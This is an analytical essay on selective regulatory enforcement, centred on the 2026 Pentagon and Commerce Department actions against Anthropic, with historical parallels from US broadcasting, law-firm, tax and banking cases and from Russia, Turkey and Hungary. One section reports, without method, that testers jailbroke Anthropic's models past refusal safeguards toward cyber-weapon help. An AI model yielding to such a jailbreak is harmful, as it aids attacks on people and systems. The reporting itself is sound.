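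Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act was aimed at deception and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that a supplier can now become a security risk by openly enforcing its license terms. The judges did not divide simply by party, since George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, Trump appointed the two judges in the majority, and Biden appointed Lin.

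Neither case is over. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The government's appeal of her March order was still pending in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By then, the designation under the 2018 act had lasted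 262 days.

### Whether the Pentagon punished speech or a refusal

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

The Pentagon's reasons were partly about the technology. In his memo, Michael described Claude as a black box that might hide biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. He also cited a call in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the call to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the call was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to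 that use.

In the lawsuit, Anthropic rebutted the claim that it could disable Claude by showing that it could not reach a model once the model was running on military systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he mentioned only the risk that a new version might contain something harmful. That risk is harder to dismiss. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like ordinary hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The D.C. Circuit took the risk seriously because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains each one.

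But a new version of any company's model could hide something. Lin noted that the government conceded this, which left "trust" as its only reason for singling out Anthropic. Distrust is a proper reason, and belongs to *v*, if officials think a supplier might withhold its product in wartime. It is an improper one, and belongs to *s*, if the supplier embarrassed them. Michael gives both kinds of reason in his memo, where he complains of the usage restrictions and the call about the operation, and also of Anthropic "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

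The government had a serious argument that it was not retaliating against Anthropic for its advocacy. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in the contract for two years while the Pentagon praised the company. No official had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

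The breadth of the response is the best evidence of punishment. A refusal to allow all lawful uses explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, and perhaps why it would keep Claude out of its contractors' military work, but not why a company that makes boots for the Army should have to stop using Claude for payroll, or why the federal housing regulator should drop it. Lin considered those wider measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the refusal explains more plausibly. The two courts disagree partly because they were judging different actions.

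The government's strongest argument is about who should control weapons. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, filed a brief supporting the government. In a statement on Lin's ruling, it accepted that national security must not end judicial review, but argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit shared the worry. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. That danger is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

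No other developer is known to have refused the clause and escaped punishment, so Anthropic's treatment cannot be compared directly with a rival's. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

### The letter of June 12

The Commerce Department acted much faster. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" Anthropic's models, or get around the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a license to give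 any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

Export controls usually work through published rules that cover everyone who sells a certain kind of product. The department probably used an "is informed" letter instead, which immediately imposes a license requirement on only the company that receives it. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They are useful in an emergency because a published rule would give foreign buyers time to stock up. But a published rule for models with a certain capability would have covered Anthropic's rivals too.

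Export law fits an AI model awkwardly. Rozenshtein, who supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case but finds some legal basis for the June order, goes through what the department might have been controlling:

- **The model's weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are a piece of technology that someone could copy abroad. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from the models, including researchers who might have fixed the flaw.
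- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify stopping those answers. It would justify a complete ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them.
- **Any use of the model.** Officials have not traditionally treated foreign use of software on American servers as an export. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not reach that far.

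Courts had little time to settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer that said losing the models threatened its survival, filed the first lawsuit on June 23. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, 18 days after the letter and a week after the suit. Anthropic had won its March injunction 17 days after filing. If it had sued on June 12 and a judge had moved just as quickly, the injunction would have come on June 29, and a one-week hold would have delayed its effect until July 6. At the invented loss of $30 million a day used earlier, an 18-day shutdown costs $540 million. An official could impose that loss with an order that a judge would later find illegal.

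### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

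According to Anthropic, a tester found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities. The government knew about these vulnerabilities before Fable 5 came out, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic also complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company objected to a recall over one narrow flaw when hundreds of millions of people used the model.

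Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was, and nobody has published a technical finding that would settle it. Rasser could not establish whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power but also competes with it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the government and the industry had no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak must be before officials should act. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

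Only Anthropic received a letter, although GPT-5.5 may have had the same flaw. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This looks like selective enforcement, but Sacks's account offers a legitimate reason for it, since a regulator may treat a company that refuses to fix a flaw more harshly than one that cooperates. To test that reason, an outsider would need to know whether officials had asked OpenAI to fix GPT-5.5 and how OpenAI responded.

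### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the program for showing new models to the government before release. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials were to write a framework for the program by August 1. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts the public did not know, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

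Some of the secrecy may be justified, because the order calls for classified tests, and listing the weaknesses they cover would help an attacker. But the government could publish the criteria for coverage and the review deadlines without revealing the tests. Under a secret framework, a company that waits 30 days cannot know whether the rules required the wait. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and leaving out the Democrats.

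The program's first big test came before the framework was finished. On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said it was doing this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and the launch began the next day. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

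OpenAI waited 13 days. If the White House's account is right, no official made a decision that OpenAI could have challenged. Executive Order 14409 would have done little to help OpenAI in court, because its clause against mandatory licensing does not stop a company from agreeing to a request.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to agree. Doing so delayed wider sales by less than two weeks, and Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI made the choice. In the earlier formula, *C* was small and the letter to Anthropic had just raised every developer's estimate of *p*. OpenAI may also have thought the request was sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol was later involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so officials had reason to want more time with it. Altman later called the review "a very productive process", but he might well have said that whether OpenAI agreed with the government or was afraid to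 complain.

OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble in both episodes, as company B did in the theoretical example. The Clearinghouse's record of the case lists no rival developer among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and several trade associations filed another. Rivals may have been content to let the associations object for them, or may have thought the Pentagon was right.

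### Risk and hostility in the June order

There is good reason to suspect that hostility played a part in the June export controls. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since March. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, not Hegseth, sent the letter, and he may have had other reasons.

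Other facts suggest the concern was real. Officials had worked with Anthropic in April on using Mythos for cyber defense, so they knew what such a model could do. Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, which would be surprising if the government wanted to destroy the company. The government also asked OpenAI, which it was not fighting, to hold back GPT-5.6. But a request before a launch harms a company much less than a shutdown afterward, and an official with a grudge could have used a real flaw as an excuse.

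Even critics of the June order, such as the Center for American Progress, accept that its motive may have been legitimate. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but he wants a formal review process even if the government's technical case was sound.

The government's motive in March is easier to judge because Anthropic sued. The government had to hand over its records, which showed that the memos came after the announcement. Anthropic gave Lin the email about being "very close" to a deal, and the Pentagon changed its stated reasons during the lawsuit. The Commerce Department has not published the June letter. The department's records might show whether officials examined other models for the same flaw before writing to Anthropic.

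## Earlier American cases of selective enforcement

Proof of an official's motive tends to come out years later, so older disputes in other industries can help. Several involved powers like those in the AI bills, and they took place under presidents of both parties.

### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

In the 1970s, an American television station had to renew its Federal Communications Commission (FCC) license every three years, and outsiders could oppose the renewal or apply for the same channel. When The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, its parent company owned two Florida stations, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami.

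In September 1972, President Nixon told two aides that The Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" and mentioned its television holdings. Simon Tam's Notice & Comment essay *The Sanction Is the Docket* recounts that the White House aide Charles Colson then had to find out which of the company's licenses were coming up for renewal. License challenges to both of the company's Florida stations followed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ideological plugola and media bias* attributes them to Nixon allies. The tape proves what Nixon wanted, but not that the White House organized the challenges. The idea of challenging licenses was older than Watergate, since the Miller Center's log of an earlier White House tape lists license renewals, challenges and the president's instructions among the subjects discussed.

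The challenges failed, and the company kept both licenses. But Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* that the defense took two and a half years and cost more than $1 million. No official had to sign an order against the company, because private groups could challenge the licenses themselves. An AI licensing law might give outsiders a similar right to object, to let them expose a dangerous model that officials were ignoring. The president's allies could also use that right against company A.

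On a tape from July 1971, Nixon told Colson to hold back an antitrust suit against the television networks if threatening to sue would affect their programs more than suing. The Justice Department sued in April 1972. After a court dismissed the case, the department filed it again under President Ford, and all three networks eventually settled. Officials who did not share Nixon's motive evidently thought the case was sound, so the legal merit of a case does not rule out an improper motive for bringing it.

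Democrats had also used broadcasting rules against their opponents. In the 1960s, party operatives organized complaints against right-wing radio stations under the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views. *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (Ray, 1990), which draws on the author's 17 years as head of the FCC's complaints division, found that politics had swayed licensing decisions under both parties.

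### The FCC and ABC, 2025–2026

On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed three complaints about election coverage by ABC, CBS and NBC stations, and a petition against a Fox station. Six days later, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the agency revived the three complaints but not the Fox petition. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) presents this as favoritism. The episode comes close to testing whether swapping two companies' names would change the outcome, but the cases differed because the Fox petition opposed a license renewal and relied mainly on a voting-machine company's defamation claims.

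In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could take action on Kimmel or face "additional work for the FCC". ABC suspended the show within hours, although the FCC had issued no order, and restored it several days later.

On April 27, 2026, Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day, the FCC gave ABC's eight stations 30 days to apply for license renewal, although their licenses were not due to expire until between 2028 and 2031. According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), the agency had not used its power to require early renewal for more than half a century.

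The government's stated reason was a year-old investigation into whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had discriminated in employment through its diversity programs. FCC rules allow an early review when the agency considers one "essential" to an investigation. The FCC's *Order* (2026) declares the review essential but does not explain why more document requests would not have been enough. It also widens the inquiry to whether the stations had served the public interest. Carr denied having decided the outcome in advance, and *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes him as promising to "follow the facts and the law". By October, Carr was arguing that Disney had sued too early and in the wrong court (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*).

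ABC was unlikely to lose its licenses soon. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three FCC commissioners, noted in a press statement that revoking a license could take years (*Gomez*, 2026). Tam argues that the open proceeding was itself the punishment, because the company has to pay lawyers and reassure advertisers for as long as it lasts. ABC counts more than 600 requests and 13,000 pages of documents across two FCC investigations. It also notes that the law forbids the agency to renew a license more than 30 days before it expires, so an early review could go against ABC but could not yet renew its licenses.

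ABC sued on August 18, and Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review of its licenses on November 25. ABC had waited 112 days to sue, which accounts for more than half of the 211 days between the FCC's order and the ruling. AliKhan wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric as "marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC says it is wrong on the facts and the law. AliKhan refused a broader order against informal threats because ABC had not specified what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). Carr could therefore still give another interview like the one in September 2025.

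This case weakens the assumption that a president would find a commission much harder to direct than a cabinet secretary. A division chief in one of the FCC's bureaus signed the April order without a vote by the commissioners. If an AI law gave licensing to a commission but let the chairman's staff open reviews, a hostile official would need only the chairman's cooperation to open one.

### The law-firm orders of 2025

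Trump's executive orders against law firms threatened the lawyers' security clearances, their entry to federal buildings, and their clients' government contracts. The orders also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firms, so a client that wanted to keep its federal contracts had a reason to change lawyers. A year later, Hegseth's order to military contractors put similar pressure on Anthropic's customers.

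Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reports that Trump said the firms had "weaponized" the legal system. The orders also accused them of discriminatory hiring. Motive was unusually easy to establish because the orders included complaints about the firms' past clients, cases and lawyers. At the first hearing, Judge Beryl Howell compared the government's position to the Queen of Hearts shouting "Off with their heads!" in *Alice in Wonderland*, as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025).

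Four firms sued, and trial judges ruled for all of them:

| Firm | Date of the order | Days until a judge first paused parts of it | Days until the trial judge struck it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6, 2025 | 6 | 57 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25, 2025 | 3 | 59 |
| WilmerHale | March 27, 2025 | 1 | 61 |
| Susman Godfrey | April 9, 2025 | 6 | 79 |

The first pauses mostly concerned contracts and access to buildings, and left the security clearances for later. The government has defended the clearance provisions most firmly. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that no court may review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in March 2026 but then decided to continue them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ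 to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief in the case, describes the argument before three appeals judges that May.

Nine other firms made deals with Trump in March and April 2025, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported. Of these, only Paul Weiss had received an order, which Trump withdrew a week later in return for $40 million of such work and some changes to the firm's policies. The quick withdrawal is evidence about the order's motive, because free legal work doesn't affect whether a firm's lawyers can keep secrets.

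Paul Weiss had revenue of about $2.6 billion a year, so the concession was cheap compared with losing its largest clients. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that the order could have destroyed the firm, and that competitors had tried to recruit its clients and lawyers instead of supporting it. Company B makes the same choice in the theoretical game. More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the ten largest did.

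Settling did not end the pressure. In July 2026, Masnick wrote in *paul weiss*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that the deals were causing new conflicts with Trump. Masnick also cited reporting by the legal writer David Lat that large firms were mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration. That absence may be the greater harm, because it leaves people who want to challenge the government with fewer lawyers to choose from.

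### TikTok and the law that nobody enforced

In 2024, Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. The Biden administration left enforcement to its successor. On January 20, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the pause several times. The statute allowed only one extension, of 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced.

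An app store that carried TikTok risked a penalty of $5,000 per user. With 170 million American users, that could in theory come to $850 billion, so Apple and Google removed the app. They restored it in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them they would not be prosecuted. Her letters to the companies became public in July, after a software engineer sued for them. In the letters, Bondi wrote that the companies had not broken the law and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them.

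Trump said he wanted to negotiate a sale without cutting off an app that so many Americans used. He had also said he had a warm spot for TikTok because he thought it had helped him win young voters. Either reason could explain the pause in enforcement. The pause ended in January 2026, a year after the law took effect, when a new joint venture took over the American business.

No court ordered the government to enforce the law, which left enforcement to the attorney general. An AI statute with a single federal enforcer could fail in the same way, and the president could promise the cloud companies hosting B's models that they would face no penalty. Such a promise also gives the president leverage over those companies. The government usually has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a later administration might sue Apple and Google and argue that Bondi's letters do not bind it. Until that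 deadline passes, both companies have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is president.

### The tax agency and the Tea Party

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether an organization qualifies for tax exemption. Starting in 2010, staff in its Cincinnati office gave extra review to applications containing words such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". Checking for political campaigning was a legitimate task, because the law limits how much of it such groups may do, but a group's name is a poor guide to how much it campaigns.

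A May 2013 audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration covered 296 applications that the IRS had set aside for possible political activity. The agency had rejected none, but 160 were still open after 206 to 1,138 days. Staff had also asked for unnecessary information, including the names of donors. A group could wait through two elections without a decision it could appeal.

Many Republicans concluded that the Obama administration had targeted its opponents through the IRS. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in October 2015 without charges, having found mismanagement and poor judgment but no evidence that officials had acted from political bias. A Senate committee also found mismanagement, but its Republican and Democratic members disagreed about bias. In September 2017, the inspector general reported that the IRS had also selected applications using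 terms associated with the left, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN successors". That finding weakens the claim that only conservatives were singled out, but it does not show that the IRS treated both sides equally. The IRS apologized to conservative groups in an October 2017 settlement, more than seven years after the practice began.

Broad powers to demand documents, like those in S. 2938, could harm an AI company in the same way. The IRS case suggests this can happen without a hostile president, because staff with too many files may choose a crude shortcut and then leave the cases unfinished. An outside auditor could find the pattern because the IRS had kept its search terms and the dates of its files. If an AI regulator recorded neither, even an honest inspector might be unable to tell whether A had waited longer than B.

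### Operation Choke Point

In 2013, the Justice Department began investigating banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. It sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment companies, on the theory that cutting off payments would stop a fraud faster than pursuing each merchant. It focused particularly on payday lenders, which make small loans at high interest. At the time, guidance to banks from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, listed examples of merchants the agency associated with high risk, including payday lenders and firearms sellers alongside outright frauds. Some legal businesses then lost their bank accounts and blamed the government.

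A May 2014 report by the Republican staff of the House oversight committee accused the department of trying to choke off lawful industries. In 2015, the department's ethics office found that some of the lawyers had a low opinion of payday lending, but it did not find that they had set out to close lawful businesses. The FDIC's inspector general called that agency's part in the operation inconsequential, although it also found that some staff were hostile to payday lenders. The two investigations found little support for the charge, but they did not rule out that banks had dropped lawful customers to avoid trouble.

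The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in August 2017, about four years after it began. The payday lenders' lawsuit against the regulators lasted until 2019. A customer dropped by its bank has trouble suing because the bank made the decision and may have had its own reasons. Dickinson argues that agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement when formal rules take too long to write, which makes it harder for the public to hold them accountable.

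AI developers depend on a few suppliers in much the same way. A regulator could ask a cloud company what it knew about the risks of its "high-risk" customers, and the company might decide that A's business was not worth the trouble. If the regulator had to put such requests in writing and send A a copy, A would at least know whom to sue. But the copy would also warn a developer that was hiding something, so the rule would need an exception for secret investigations.

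### AT&T and Time Warner

During the 2016 campaign, Trump promised to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, a network he often attacked. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger in November 2017. Makan Delrahim, who led its antitrust division, had said before joining the government that he did not see the deal as a major antitrust problem. AT&T suspected that Trump had ordered the suit and asked for records of communications between the White House and the department.

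Judge Richard Leon refused the request in February 2018, finding that AT&T had not credibly shown that the government had singled it out. The department had a real argument about competition, since AT&T could charge rival television services more for Time Warner's channels. Delrahim denied taking orders from the White House. In 2019, *The New Yorker* reported that Trump had told an adviser to make sure the suit went ahead, but nobody has shown that the instruction reached Delrahim.

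AT&T won anyway in June 2018, when Leon ruled that the government had failed to prove that the merger would harm competition. An appeals court agreed in February 2019. AT&T did not have to prove a bad motive, because merger law required the government to prove its case before a judge could block the deal. Anthropic's first proposed safeguard would put the same burden on an AI regulator. AT&T still had to wait 204 days after the government sued for the ruling that let it complete the purchase.

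### What quiet compliance leaves out

In these cases, officials often used an existing power or investigation, so they had a lawful reason to cite when they targeted a critic. Delay caused much of the harm, and targets that sued usually won, although the victory could come too late. The cases also give some support to both sides of the argument over a new AI statute. The broadcasting cases support the warning that officials will use licenses as leverage. But the law-firm orders relied on security clearances, access to federal buildings and government contracts, and would have been possible without any licensing law.

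A handful of cases is too few to estimate how common such abuse is. Each became known because someone made a recording, filed a lawsuit or persuaded investigators to look. Large targets are also overrepresented, since most companies, unlike Disney, cannot pay for years of litigation. Publicity can also exaggerate abuse, because politicians gain from accusing the other party even when the evidence is weak, as it was for parts of the Choke Point story.

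ABC's lawsuit provides rare evidence of quiet compliance. ABC admits that no political candidate had appeared on its talk show *The View* since the FCC began asking about a guest in February 2026, and that producers had passed over several possible guests and video clips because of the pressure. It also admits that in July it livestreamed a presidential address it would not normally have streamed. Viewers would have noticed nothing unusual about either decision, and if ABC had not sued, there would probably be no public record of its reasons.

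## Other countries: how neutral rules became tools against chosen firms

In most of the American cases, a judge eventually ruled for the company that sued. Scholars of rule by law study how governments with weaker courts use statutes against opponents while still holding elections and keeping judges in office.

*Autocratic Legalism* (Kim Lane Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who use their victories and a series of legal changes to remove the limits on their own power. Its main example is Hungary after 2010, where Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote and could then change the constitution by itself. Such leaders apply economic pressure that an outsider could mistake for bad luck in business, or evict an opponent over a small technical violation, but they rarely jail their critics. Courts seldom stop this because constitutions protect people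 far better from torture and censorship than from inspections.

*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) focuses more on existing laws, many of them the same as laws in democracies. Officials prosecute a critic for tax evasion or fraud, often with enough evidence to convict, which makes a political motive hard to detect. Varol quotes a saying attributed to a former president of Peru: "For my friends, everything. For my enemies, the law." He finds the practice in democracies too. Alabama, for example, prosecuted Martin Luther King Jr. on tax charges, and a jury acquitted him.

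Scheppele and Varol agree that rulers rely heavily on ordinary, neutral-looking rules. Much of the earlier research, including work by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, instead stresses how rulers get around formal rules, and Varol accepts that informal pressure still matters. Javier Corrales, who first used the phrase "autocratic legalism" to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, includes in it the non-use of law, meaning a leader's failure to enforce laws that stand in the way. Scheppele puts more weight on new laws. The theory grew out of a handful of countries, and *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, by de Sa e Silva, describes a project that tested its assumptions on Brazil, India and South Africa.

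Many rulers powerful enough to close the courts keep them open. Ginsburg and Moustafa, in *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics*, give five reasons: courts can sideline opponents, make the government look lawful, discipline junior officials, reassure investors, and take the blame for unpopular policies. Judges must sometimes rule against the government to make it look lawful. The resulting system can resemble Fraenkel's dual state. Moustafa (2014), in *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes*, notes that scholars once dismissed these courts as "mere pawns" and now study them closely.

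### Yukos: a tax bill that was partly justified

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company in 2003. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, funded opposition parties and critical media, and in April of that year he confirmed he would go into politics. Over the next three years, the government bankrupted the company with multibillion-dollar claims for unpaid tax (OSW, *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’*, 2025). In December 2004, it auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing business to an unknown bidder, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

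Yukos had a real tax problem. It had sold oil through trading companies registered in low-tax regions, some of which did little business there. In 2014, an international tribunal in The Hague cut the majority shareholders' damages by a quarter because of their part in these arrangements, but still awarded them more than $50 billion. Meerdink (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end*, explains that the tribunal found an unlawful expropriation. The tribunal concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and that collecting tax was secondary.

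The European Court of Human Rights examined many of the same events and did not find a political purpose. In 2011, it ruled that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defense and had collected the debts too harshly. But it found that Yukos had not shown that officials treated similar companies better, and it later found too little evidence that the prosecution of Khodorkovsky was political. The court applied a very demanding standard of proof, whereas the tribunal was willing to infer a motive from the whole course of events. Varol points out that such a ruling helps the government, which can present it as outside approval.

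The shareholders spent more than a decade defending the award in court. A Dutch court annulled it in 2016, and an appeals court restored it in 2020. The Jerusalem Post lists three further rulings, in 2021, 2024 and October 2025, the last of which ended Russia's challenges in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court called the October 2025 ruling "a definitive end", according to AP (2025). By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest.

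The shareholders still have to make Russia pay. London's High Court confirmed in March 2026 that they could enforce the award in England, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* quotes the court on the "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost. A federal court in Washington was meanwhile considering pausing a similar suit until a higher court ruled on the same issue, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*. Even full payment would not restore the company or the political career Khodorkovsky had planned in 2003.

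### Dogan: a smaller fine that still changed who owned the news

In 2009, Turkish tax authorities fined Dogan, the country's largest media group, $2.5 billion. A few months earlier, Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdogan had asked the public to boycott its newspapers over their critical coverage. The government called the fine an ordinary tax matter, and Erdogan compared it to the American prosecution of Al Capone for tax evasion. In part of the dispute that year, tax inspectors accused Dogan of recording a sale of shares in the wrong year to avoid tax. Such disputes are common, and Dogan may have owed some tax.

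The authorities eventually reduced the fine to about $600 million, less than a quarter of the original. By then, Varol reports, the group had been forced to sell two of Turkey's largest newspapers and its main television station. It sold most of its remaining media to a group friendly to the government in 2018. The reduction in the fine came too late to protect Dogan, which had to raise money and reassure lenders while the larger figure was still possible.

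An inspection can hurt a company before inspectors find anything. In the summer of 2013, a hotel owned by Koc, Turkey's largest company, sheltered protesters from tear gas. Erdogan accused Koc of aiding unlawful activity, and within weeks finance ministry inspectors raided three of its energy companies. The ministry called the audits routine. Koc lost about $930 million in market value in one day, according to an estimate Varol cites.

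Koc's energy companies had nothing to do with the hotel, but they needed government licenses. Most large Turkish media companies also belonged to groups with other businesses, so officials could reward or punish a newspaper through its owner's contracts and taxes. Several leading AI developers belong to large technology companies, so officials could press them through the parent company as well as through a cloud supplier.

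### Klubrádió: a rule that left officials no choice

Klubrádió, a Budapest radio station critical of the government, lost its frequency after Hungary's Media Council refused in September 2020 to renew its seven-year contract. The contract allowed a five-year renewal, but the council refused because the station had twice failed to file a monthly report on broadcasting quotas. Under Hungarian law, a repeated violation automatically ruled out renewal, even if it was minor and the station had already paid a penalty and corrected it.

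Klubrádió then competed for the same frequency in an open tender. It went off the air in February 2021, and in March the council rejected its application. Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) lists some of the faults: the application lacked a description of one program, and two forms gave times that differed by five minutes. The council also objected to the station's finances for reasons not mentioned in the tender conditions. In an earlier dispute, the council had complained that the station had not signed the blank backs of a contract's pages.

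The council argued that it had only applied the law, and Hungary's highest courts accepted this defense. The supreme court ruled in September 2021 that the council had no discretion once the station had broken the rule twice. The Constitutional Court rejected the station's complaint the following February (Sorbán 2026, *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful*).

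The EU's highest court disagreed on February 26, 2026, in a case brought by the European Commission. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), the automatic rule itself was disproportionate because it treated trivial and serious faults alike. The court also found that the decisions violated freedom of expression. Hungary argued that nobody had silenced Klubrádió because it still broadcast online, but the judges considered the audience it had lost. The station could win on proportionality without a recording that revealed an official's motive or an example of another station that had made the same mistakes and kept its license.

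Legislators often make penalties automatic to prevent favoritism, but officials still decide whose paperwork to check. Suppose an AI law required canceling a developer's license after two late incident reports. An official could check every report from company A and none from company B, cancel A's license, and truthfully tell a judge that the law required it. Letting developers correct small faults and matching penalties to the offense would give A some protection. It would also let the official forgive B for something serious, so the corrections would have to be on record.

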